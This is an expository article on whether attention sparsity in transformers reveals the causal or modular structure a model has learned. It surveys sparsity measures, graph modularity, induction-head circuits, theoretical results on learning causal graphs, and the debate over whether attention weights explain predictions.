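# Does attention sparsity reveal the modular structure a transformer has learned?

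## What attention sparsity and modular structure mean

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and uses an operation called attention to move information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. For each word, attention assigns a weight to every word it can draw on. Often a few words receive most of the weight, which is called attention sparsity. Those words differ from text to text.

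A table of attention weights resembles a wiring diagram, and people often treat it as one. Some take it to show which parts of the data depend on which. Others go further and take it to show how the network divides its work into parts with separate jobs, much as a program is divided into functions. Both readings are disputed, partly because "sparse" and "modular" each cover several properties that need not occur together.

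### How attention works

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original transformer). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the vector that was already there. A token's vector is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far, and the usual name for that running sum is the residual stream. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, write one step of it as

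$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)),$$

where $x_\ell$ is the vector before the step, LN rescales it to a standard size, and $F$ is either attention or a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network handles each token separately. Attention is the only step at which information can pass from one token to another, which is why people look there first for structure.

The unit of attention is the head. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together decide how strongly $i$ reads from $j$, and the value of $j$ is what $i$ then receives. In symbols,

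$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_t \exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The first formula is the softmax function. It exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the weights $a_{ij}$ for each reading token add up to 1. The output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with $d = 64$. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity so that no token can read from its own future.

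Take a head reading the four tokens "Mary left because she". Suppose that for the last token the scores, after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 4.575 for "Mary" and 0 for the other three. Since $e^{4.575}$ is about 97, the weights come out as 97/100, 1/100, 1/100 and 1/100. With some equally invented scores for the earlier tokens, the whole attention pattern might be:

| Reading token | Mary | left | because | she |
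|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1.00 | masked | masked | masked |
| left | 0.50 | 0.50 | masked | masked |
| because | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | masked |
| she | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each unmasked entry is an attention edge, through which one token position can receive information from another within this head. The last row would probably seem meaningful to a reader, since "she" refers to Mary. One head's table covers only a single step. In the next layer, another token can attend to "she" and receive information that "she" received from "Mary", without a direct edge to "Mary".

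### Measuring sparsity when no weight is zero

An exponential is always positive, so softmax never gives an unmasked token a weight of exactly zero (rounding in the computer aside). *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) calls softmax output dense because even irrelevant regions of an image get some of the weight. Larger scores don't change this. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 when $d = 64$, the gap of 4.575 in the example would be 36.6, and each of the three minor weights would fall to about one part in $10^{16}$ but remain positive.

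Calling a softmax pattern sparse requires a measure, and the simplest uses a threshold. Muhtar and colleagues count the weights below some small number $\epsilon$ and divide by $T^2$, the number of cells in a table for $T$ tokens. In the table above, three of the ten unmasked weights fall below 0.05, which is 30%. Dividing by all sixteen cells and counting the masked ones as zeros gives 56%, and in a long text the mask alone brings the figure to nearly half. Some newer attention mechanisms can produce true zeros, which can be counted without a threshold. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) counts exact zeros and divides by the number of entries that the mask permits.

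The effect of a threshold also depends on sequence length. Muhtar and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens and measured all of them on sequences of 8,192. The models trained on longer sequences had more attention weights below 0.001, below 0.0001 and below 0.000001. The first result is weak evidence of concentration, because a token that spread its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens would give each one 0.00012 and score as completely sparse at a threshold of 0.001. The two lower thresholds don't have this problem at that length.

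A second measure is the number of top-ranked tokens needed to reach a given share of the weight. (The reverse, the share held by the top $k$ tokens, is called top-$k$ mass.) For "she", reaching 90% takes one token, 98% takes two, and 99.5% takes all four. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) applies this measure to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on 50 samples of 4,000 tokens pieced together from Wikipedia articles. For the last token of each sample, a small number of the 4,000 tokens held 75% of the weight. Attention was more spread out in the first layer than in the deeper ones. In a further test, the models could use only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens at each step. On benchmark questions of about 1,000 tokens, the newest Llama models did as well with ten tokens as with all of them. These results support the common claim that attention is sparse.

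Entropy needs no cut-off. For one row of the table it is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j,$$

in units called nats, and $e^H$ is an effective number of tokens. An even spread over $n$ tokens gives exactly $n$. The row for "she" has an entropy of about 0.17 nats, or 1.2 effective tokens, and the row for "because" has 1.04 nats, or 2.8. Entropy can track the top-ranked count closely. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) compares the two in a video model, Wan2.2-A14B, and finds that entropy accounts for 94 to 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the share of tokens needed for a fixed amount of weight.

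The threshold count is the measure that misleads most easily. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) analyzes scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, which is about what an untrained head would produce. At a suitably calibrated threshold, the number of large weights grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a heat map looks very sparse. Yet collecting 90% of the weight takes about 61% of all the tokens, because the many small weights together hold most of the total.

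Coverage depends on how fast the scores fall across the whole ranking. Let $G(j)$ be the gap between the highest score and the $j$-th highest. If $G(j)$ is at least $\gamma \log j$ at every rank, for some $\gamma$ above 1, then a fixed number of tokens is enough at any text length. With $\gamma = 2$, ten tokens always hold at least 90% of the weight, by Yang and Li's bound. If the gap grows more slowly than $\log j$, the number of tokens needed must grow with the text. When $G(j)$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log j$, that number is at least 45 out of 10,000 and 450 out of a million. Because the condition has to hold for the entire ranking, short texts are unreliable for predicting how many tokens long texts need. When Yang and Li fitted the profile of scores at about 4,000 tokens and used it to predict the number needed at 128,000, they were off by a factor of more than 1.5.

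Even when a sparse attention pattern has good coverage, we can't tell from the weights alone how dropping the remaining tokens would affect the head's output. Suppose the top tokens hold 90% of the weight, and we drop the rest and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the values of the dropped tokens cancel, the output hardly changes. If they all point the same way, it can shift by up to a fifth of the length of the largest value vector. A head's exact output also isn't always the best one for the task. In Yang and Li's model of a search for one informative token among noisy ones, dropping the noisy tokens can beat exact attention, while exact attention does better for tasks that need an average over many tokens.

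### Three structures that share a name

"Modular structure" can refer to the data, to the network, or to a graph that somebody has drawn of either.

The structure in the data is which variables affect which others, and it can be drawn as a graph with an edge from each variable to those it affects. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a paper on a transformer that predicts how a scene will change, gives the example of two billiard balls. While the balls are far apart, neither can influence where the other goes next, so there is no edge between them. When they are about to collide, the next state of each depends on the current state of the other, so an edge appears. The graph for a particular state is called the local causal graph. It contains the edges of the graph that covers all states, except any edge from variable $i$ to variable $j$ where, in the neighbourhood of the current state,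 $j$ is independent of $i$ given the other variables that act on $j$.

The graph for all states is much less informative. On a table with ten balls, any ball can hit any other at some point, so that graph has all 90 directed edges between different balls. When just one pair is about to collide, the local causal graph has only two. An input-dependent attention pattern could in principle match the local graph, since both change from one moment to the next. But the local graph is a property of the table and doesn't depend on any network trained on it.

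A functional module in a network is a set of components that together do one job and that can be removed or changed with little effect on other jobs. If switching off five particular heads ruined a model's ability to close brackets but left its French intact, those heads would be a good candidate for a module. Modules are made up of heads, neurons and learned features, whereas an attention pattern describes connections between token positions. A head with a sparse pattern could take part in a dozen unrelated jobs, and a head whose job is to estimate the average tone of a text would need a pattern spread over the whole text. Further evidence is therefore needed to get from the finding that a head reads from few tokens to the conclusion that it belongs to a separate module.

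### When a graph splits into groups

The third meaning comes from network science, where a graph is modular if its nodes fall into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed the standard score for this, the modularity score $Q$. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share one would expect if each node kept its number of links but the links fell at random. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, write it as

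$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{A} e(A) \;-\; \frac{1}{4m^2}\sum_{A} \mathrm{vol}(A)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of links in the graph, the sums run over the groups $A$, $e(A)$ is the number of links inside a group, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ adds up the link counts of the group's nodes. The score of a graph is the best $Q$ that any division into groups achieves. It is never below 0, because putting all the nodes in one group gives exactly 0, and it is always below 1. Newman and Girvan found that networks with real communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

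A sparse graph is not necessarily modular. One graph with eight nodes has two separate groups of four, with every node linked to the other three in its group. All 12 links are inside a group, so the first term is 1. Each group has a volume of 12, so the second term is $(144 + 144)/576 = 0.5$, and $Q = 0.5$.

Now arrange the eight nodes as a star, with one hub linked to seven others. This graph has only 7 links and is a good deal sparser. Keep $a$ of the outer nodes with the hub and put the other $7 - a$ in a second group. The formula gives

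$$Q = \frac{a}{7} - \frac{(7+a)^2 + (7-a)^2}{196} = -\frac{(7-a)^2}{98},$$

which is negative unless $a = 7$, when there is only one group and $Q$ is 0. Breaking the second group up further doesn't help. The best score for the star is 0, and *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs* (2016) gives the same answer for stars of any size. This matters for attention because a star is a common shape there. Any head in which every token reads mainly from the first one (an attention sink) produces it.

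Sparsity doesn't rule out modularity either. The same eight nodes arranged in a line also have 7 links, but dividing the line into runs of three, two and three nodes gives a $Q$ of about 0.38. Both the star and the line are trees, meaning connected graphs with no loops, and no connected graph on eight nodes can have fewer links. Bagrow (2012) showed in *Communities and bottlenecks* that trees can reach scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, although few people would think of them as modular. Modularity depends on where the links are. As Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, a good division has not merely few links between groups but fewer than chance would produce, and some networks have no such division.

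A high $Q$ computed from attention may reflect sparsity alone, because random graphs can also score very high if they are sparse enough. McDiarmid and Skerman report that when nodes have about one link each on average, or fewer, the best $Q$ of a large random graph is close to 1. As the average number of links $c$ rises, the score falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{c}$, and for large graphs it almost surely stays below $3.06/\sqrt{c}$. A random graph with 100 links per node would thus score under 0.31. If a researcher deletes every edge of an attention pattern below a threshold and looks for groups in what is left, raising the threshold removes more edges and can increase $Q$ even if the pattern has no groups. The fair comparison is with random graphs that have the same number of links. A random division of the same graph is a poor baseline for the best division, because it scores below zero on average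 and nearly any other division would beat it.

The score also has a resolution limit. In a graph with 5,000 links, the highest-scoring division never splits a detached cluster of fewer than 100 links, even if the cluster consists of two dense halves joined by a single link. A small module in a large network could therefore go undetected. $Q$ in this form also ignores the direction of links, whereas attention edges are directed.

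### Finding out what a component does

Researchers intervene on a network to see what happens inside it when a component changes, which none of these scores measures. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and seeing what stops working. Muhtar and colleagues apply a version of it to whole layers by skipping one layer and measuring how much the updates made by each later layer change. A layer gets a low score if no later layer depends on it, even if it looked active.

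Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. Researchers run the model on two inputs and insert a component's activity from one run into the other. Suppose the first text is "Vera Lindt arrived. Vera" and the second is "Vera Okoro arrived. Vera". A model that detects the repetition will continue the first with "Lindt" and the second with "Okoro". If the model continues the first text with "Okoro" when one head's output is replaced with its output from the second run, that head was passing on the surname.

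A head that does this is called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the usual account, it depends on a head in an earlier layer that records in each token's vector which token came just before. The vector for "Lindt" then contains information about the first "Vera", the query of the second "Vera" matches that information, and almost all the attention weight goes to "Lindt". The two heads form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. The induction head's attention pattern shows one strong edge, from the second "Vera" to "Lindt", but doesn't show that the edge exists only because of the earlier head. Ablating the earlier head would reveal the dependence.

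Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what drove the model's output. Attention weights can be a plausible explanation, in that they match what a person would have looked at, and still be unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer with quite different weights.

### The inference and four views of it

Inferring the structure of the data from an attention pattern assumes that training produces a network whose computation follows that structure, and that this computation produces attention patterns of the same shape. Either assumption could fail for a network trained on billiards. The network could predict most positions well from each ball's own speed, without learning which balls interact. Or it could learn the interactions but have each ball's token attend a little to every other, and use the feed-forward layers to select the relevant information. The causal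 graph would then be in the network but not in the attention pattern. Identifying functional modules requires a further inference, from which tokens exchange information to which components work together.

Researchers disagree about how much of this chain holds. The most optimistic view is that ordinary training already makes attention follow the structure of the data. As early as 2017, Vaswani and colleagues remarked that many heads, in the examples they had inspected, seemed to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of sentences. Sceptics hold that attention weights are poor evidence of what matters to the output, however sensible they look. A third group thinks that attention can show causal structure, but only if training penalises unnecessary edges, since ordinary training does not penalise a transformer for reading from irrelevant tokens. A fourth view is that one has to look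 for modules in the network's weights and learned features rather than in its attention patterns.

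## The view that trained attention mirrors the structure of the data

Ordinary training can put the structure of the data into attention without any penalty on unnecessary edges. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves this for one kind of task, which is built around a hidden graph. A simplified two-layer transformer learns to solve the task by encoding the graph in its first attention layer.

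### A task with a hidden graph

The data are sequences of $T$ symbols. A hidden graph, the same for every sequence, gives each position at most one parent, which is always an earlier position. The transition matrix $\pi$ changes from sequence to sequence, and $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a position holds $s'$ when its parent holds $s$. The symbol at a position without a parent (a root) is drawn according to the long-run frequencies of $\pi$. The last position is also a root, but its symbol is uniformly random, and the transformer has to predict what would follow that symbol under $\pi$.

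In one example with six positions, position 1 is the parent of 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Suppose position 6 holds an "a". To predict well, the model must find the earlier parents that hold "a" and check what their children hold, so it needs to know which position is whose parent. It can memorise the graph but not the rule, which is new each time. If every position's parent is the position before it, the task is the one an induction head solves.

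The model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. Nichani and colleagues call it a disentangled transformer, because each layer appends its output to a token's vector instead of adding it. The symbol, the position and each head's output therefore occupy separate slots. Nichani and colleagues prove that any attention-only transformer has an equivalent of this kind with the same number of layers and heads, so the change loses no generality. A single matrix replaces the product of the query and key matrices, and each block of that matrix compares one kind of slot with another.

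After training on sequences of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten, nearly all of the first layer's matrix was still close to zero. The exception was the block that compares positions with positions. This block had converged to the adjacency matrix of the graph, a table with a 1 wherever one position is another's parent and 0 elsewhere. The finished model works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and appends the parent's symbol to its own vector.
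2. In the second layer, the last position compares its own symbol with these fetched symbols and attends equally to every position whose parent's symbol matches.
3. The output is the average of the symbols at those positions. If "b" followed "a" in three cases out of four, the model gives "b" a probability of about 75%.

Only the first layer's attention pattern resembles the graph. In the second layer, the last position attends to several others even though it has no parent in the graph, so anyone who read causal edges from that layer would get them wrong.

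### Why training favours the true parents

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Early in training, the push on the attention score from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ depends on

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\ s_i = s')\right] - 1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the long-run frequency of $s'$ under the rule and the expectation runs over rules. When $j$ is the parent of $i$, this expression equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two symbols, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables. For any other $j$, it is at most the average of that value and the mutual information between $i$ and $j$. By the data processing inequality, information can only shrink as it passes along a chain of random steps. Position $i$ therefore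 shares less information with any other earlier position than with its parent, and the parent gets the largest push.

An invented example with two symbols shows how much the variety of rules makes the parent stand out. In half of the rules, a position copies its parent's symbol with probability 0.9, and in the other half it takes the opposite symbol with the same probability. Both kinds of rule contribute 0.64 for the parent, so its average is 0.64. For a grandparent, the copying rules contribute 0.512 and the flipping rules −0.512 (two flips restore the original symbol), so the average is 0. If all the rules were copying rules, the parent's average would still be higher, but the gap would be smaller, at 0.64 compared with 0.512.

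The parent's lead then grows until the parent has almost all of the attention weight. Roots get no push toward any position, so they keep attending equally to every position up to their own. In this task, gradient descent amounts to picking the most informative earlier position for each symbol. The Chow–Liu algorithm, a classical statistical method, recovers a tree the same way when the order of the variables is known.

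The proof needs several assumptions:

- No position has more than one parent, and a fair share of positions have one.
- Every transition has at least some minimum probability, and the parent's symbol makes a real difference to the child's.
- The distribution of rules treats all symbols alike and, on average, favours no transition.
- The sequence is long compared with the number of leaves in any one tree of the graph. If the first position were the parent of all the others, a sequence would show only what follows a single symbol.
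- Training uses the exact gradient, as if the data were unlimited. It adjusts only the two blocks that mattered in the experiments, first the one in layer one and then the one in layer two.

The last assumption is the furthest from normal practice, but the experiments dropped most of it. On 20 random graphs, models with all their weights free put an average of 0.837 of the attention on the true parent, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer, with a residual stream and a feed-forward network. Its average first-layer pattern again came close to the graph, except that positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token, creating edges that correspond to nothing in the data. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a position without a parent still has to attend somewhere.

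A single head can't give full weight to two parents. When positions had two or three parents, Nichani and colleagues used as many first-layer heads as parents, and each head learned a different parent for each position. They did not prove that this always happens. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for several parents in a one-layer model. But it replaces next-symbol prediction with an objective that ties each head to a different kind of parent, because otherwise several heads can learn the same one. It also assumes that the parents affect the child in distinguishable ways. The theorem is therefore better evidence about a purpose-built method for finding graphs than about ordinary training.

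### How heads find sparse patterns

Under ordinary training, heads do learn the same pattern, at least for a while. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. Each group has its own matrix, which turns the average of its four symbols into scores for the next symbol. The matrices differ in magnitude so that the most recent group matters most and the most distant group least. A natural solution assigns one head to each group. The head attends equally to the group's four positions, and its value matrix serves as the group's matrix.

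The three heads began with uniform attention. After 60 training steps, all of them attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of models that could see only the last four or the last eight symbols. The full model first came close to the four-symbol model, then to the eight-symbol one, and then moved beyond both. The model was therefore learning to use each group as it learned to attend to that group.

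This is good evidence for the optimistic view. The same sequences can be divided into groups and matrices in other ways, and nothing in the training penalised a dense pattern, yet the models consistently found the sparse solution with separate groups. The result was less clear when the groups overlapped, because several sparse solutions were then possible and the starting weights could influence which one a model reached.

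An attention edge can also be missing because the model hasn't learned a dependence that exists. Models trained on less data went through fewer stages. A model trained on 600 samples gave very little weight to the third group, although that group affected the next symbol. Heads that started out identical never got past the first group, since nothing could make them diverge.

Yüksel and colleagues prove parts of this sequence for a simpler regression problem with uncorrelated inputs, orthogonal matrices and one position per group. Their analysis also predicts that when one head starts to leave the shared pattern, the value matrices of the other heads shift to cancel the errors it introduces. They then found this shift in a trained transformer, but it is not visible in the attention patterns.

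Finding the right attention pattern can be the hardest part of a task. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to take 16 random bits and produce 16 more. Each new bit is the parity of three of the original bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. Each new bit depends on the same three positions throughout a training run, so the correct attention pattern is known exactly.

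The error stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly each time the model learned one of the output bits. During the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, two heads shifted from nearly uniform attention to the correct positions for that bit. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct entries, the model learned the whole task almost immediately. Computing a parity is evidently easy for the model once it attends to the right bits.

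They then varied both the number of bits and how many of them each output depends on:

| Original bits | What the models could learn |
|---|---|
| 8 | Every level of sparsity |
| 16 | Very sparse and very dense patterns easily; patterns that use about half the bits were the hardest |
| 32 | Almost nothing within 10,000 steps, except patterns that use one bit or all 32 |

The number of candidates may be part of the reason. There are 32 ways to choose one bit out of 32 and only one way to choose all 32, but about 601 million ways to choose 16. The optimistic view can only apply to models that train successfully. Here the failures are easy to spot, because a model that hasn't found the pattern can't do the task.

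There is also some evidence from language models. Baherwani and colleagues took Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training, and found when a model acquired a skill such as continuing a repeated sequence. They then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after that point into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the skill, so the patterns helped produce it. It doesn't show that the patterns match the structure of the data, because nobody knows the correct pattern for natural language. The models were also small, with at most 410 million parameters.

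### Thresholding the attention of a dynamics model

In the synthetic tasks above, the correct pattern depends only on position and is the same for every input, but the local causal graph of a billiard table changes from moment to moment. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, tried to infer such graphs from attention in order to generate more examples for training an agent. If two objects in a recorded scene aren't interacting, replacing the movement of one with its movement from another recording produces a new, physically valid example.

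Their method has four steps:

1. Split the scene into objects, each described by its position and velocity, and treat every object and the agent's action as one token.
2. Train a small stack of single-head attention blocks to predict the next state, using only the squared prediction error. There is no sparsity penalty.
3. For a given state, multiply the attention matrices of all the blocks.
4. Draw an edge wherever an entry of the product exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

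The multiplication accounts for indirect routes. If ball A attends to ball B with weight 0.3 in the first block, and ball C attends to A with weight 0.4 in the second, this route adds 0.12 to the entry for B's influence on C, which is enough for an edge at $\tau = 0.05$. Two weights of 0.2 would add 0.04, which is not enough on its own.

Pitis and colleagues justify the product by analogy with feed-forward networks, where multiplying the absolute weight matrices gives an upper limit on how much each output can respond to each input. For attention, the product is only an approximation, since it ignores the size of the value vectors and how a change in one object can alter the attention weights. Their blocks suit this approximation better than a standard transformer's would, because each block outputs only the weighted average of the values, with no residual stream to carry information around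 the attention step.

They tested the method in Spriteworld, a simulation of four moving, colliding shapes that provides the true local graph at every step. They trained on 40,000 transitions and measured how well the product separated true edges from absent ones across all thresholds. The transformer scored nearly perfectly. A rival model without this attention design did worse, even though it was trained with a sparsity penalty, and it detected collisions less reliably in the example shown. The score may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because each object's next state depends on its own current state. Many of the true edges therefore run from an object to itself, and these are probably the easiest to find.

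The recovered graphs were good enough to be useful. In a version of Pong with 250,000 recorded transitions, an agent trained on real data alone succeeded 78% of the time. Doubling the data with recombined examples, chosen with the help of the attention graph, raised this to 85%, while doubling it with the transformer's own predictions of the next state lowered it to 44%. The model was evidently much better at identifying which objects interact than at predicting what they would do. In Spriteworld, however, agents that used the true graph did best, and Pitis and colleagues call their lead over agents that used the learned graph sizeable.

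The method assumes that the scene has already been divided into objects and that the model receives their full state. It also needs a suitable threshold. In Spriteworld, Pitis and colleagues chose 0.05 by checking accuracy against the true graphs on validation data, which would be impossible where the graph is unknown. In Pong they chose 0.02 by inspection. A threshold also does not keep irrelevant weights small, as a penalty during training can. A later paper on the same idea, *MoCoDA* (2022), takes the local graph as given. It only hypothesises that a model with enough data and the right regularisation might learn to follow the graph without being given it.

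### Testing for independence in the deepest layer

Large weights aren't necessarily direct edges. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, treat attention as a structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some noise of its own:

$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = (I - G)^{-1}\Lambda U.$$

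$G$ holds the direct effects, $U$ the noise terms and $\Lambda$ their sizes. The matrix $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ adds up the effects along every path through the graph. The output of an attention head has the same form, $Z = AV$, with the attention matrix $A$ in place of $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ and the values $V$ in place of the noise $U$. On this reading, an attention weight measures a total effect, and one has to infer the direct effects from the total effects.

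Rohekar and colleagues run a text through a trained model, take the attention matrix $A$ from the deepest layer and compute $AA^\top$. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this matrix is proportional to the covariance of the outputs. They convert it to correlations and test pairs of tokens for partial correlation, the correlation that remains after controlling for other tokens. A standard causal discovery algorithm then builds a graph from the results.

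For example, let token 1 affect token 2 and token 2 affect token 3, with this attention matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Token 3 attends to token 1 with a weight of 0.25, so a threshold of 0.05 would put an edge between them. The correlations from $AA^\top$ are 0.707 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.577 between 2 and 3, and 0.408 between 1 and 3. The last is the product of the other two, so the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero, and the algorithm correctly leaves out the edge. It can't determine the direction of the remaining edges, because the reversed chain or a common cause at token 2 would produce the same independence. It therefore returns a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs consistent with the test results and uses circles to mark edge ends that are undecided. This graph also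 allows for hidden common causes.

Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph of a text is among these candidates, given the following assumptions:

- A structural causal model generated each training sequence.
- Once its direct causes are known, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects (the causal Markov condition).
- Every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel (faithfulness, in a different sense from the faithfulness of an explanation).
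- Each token's final vector identifies that token uniquely.

The derivation also assumes that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated, which is poorly justified. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, but that theorem concerns the distribution of sums and doesn't make the values uncorrelated. By the deepest layer, earlier layers have passed information between the tokens, so some correlation seems likely.

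The choice of layer is another difficulty. The assumption about final vectors suits models such as BERT, which learn by restoring hidden words in a text. Models that generate text learn to predict the next token instead. The two-layer model of Nichani and colleagues is one of these, and its graph is in the first layer, not the deepest.

The experiments don't resolve these doubts, because none of them compares a recovered graph with a known one. Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs to find small sets of words whose removal changes a model's prediction. For 60-token film reviews that BERT classified as positive or negative, their sets averaged 3.5 words, compared with 13.1 for a search guided by raw attention weights and 6.4 for an improved version of that search. But some of this advantage may come from the search order rather than the graph, because their procedure tries sets of one word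 first, then sets of two, and stops at the first success, while the raw-attention search adds words by hill climbing.

### When attention holds the graph

The best evidence for this view comes from models with one or two layers on tasks that require information from particular positions. Only attention can move that information between positions, and with so few layers there are few indirect ways to do it. Small transformers do learn attention patterns that match the data's graph in this setting, even without a penalty that encourages them to. These conditions are restrictive. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that attention scores reveal little of the learned structure in deep transformers, and some tasks, such as processing nested brackets, can be solved well with very different attention patterns.

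## The view that attention weights are poor evidence of what matters

In the small transformers of the last section, attention was the only way for a symbol to get from one position to another. In other networks, earlier layers have usually mixed information about the surrounding words into a word's vector before an attention layer reads it. A large weight on "waste" in a film review therefore doesn't prove that the word "waste" affected the output. In 2019 several groups tested how far such weights could be trusted, and the sceptical view rests largely on their results.

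They mostly tested text classifiers that predate today's language models. A typical one begins with a recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time in both directions and gives each word a vector $h_t$. That vector can contain information about any part of the text. A single attention layer then averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

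where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each text gets just one row of weights $\alpha_t$, which people liked to display as a heat map over the words.

### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if a heat map of attention weights explains a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

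They checked the first expectation against two measures of importance. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree about every pair of words and 0 if they agree about half the pairs. A τ of 0.37 means agreement on roughly 69% of pairs. The ranges below cover the different classes within a task:

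| Task | Recurrent network, gradient | Recurrent network, leave-one-out | Averaging network, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler network, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Its attention weights agree with the gradient much better, which suggests that the mixing of words before the attention layer causes much of the disagreement.

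On nearly all of Jain and Wallace's datasets, the gradient and the leave-one-out score agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. The many irrelevant words in a long text could lower τ because they are ranked more or less at random, as Jain and Wallace concede in part, but the same noise should also lower the agreement between the gradient and the leave-one-out score.

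To test the second expectation, "Attention is not Explanation" kept the word vectors fixed and randomly reassigned the attention weights 100 times per text. In many texts the prediction barely moved, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. The paper then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both versions. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was", while the output stayed at 0.01.

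The main exception was notes that the classifier had labelled as showing diabetes. A few words in such notes are nearly decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how much information those vectors already contained from other words. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked for a decision flip, which is a change in the class the model ranked first.

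Removing the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But in models that attend over whole sentences, removing the largest weight flipped only about 9 to 14% of decisions, even though the attention typically covered ten sentences or fewer. This is probably due partly to redundancy. If three sentences of a question are obviously about sport, removing any one of them leaves the decision unchanged, but that doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence.

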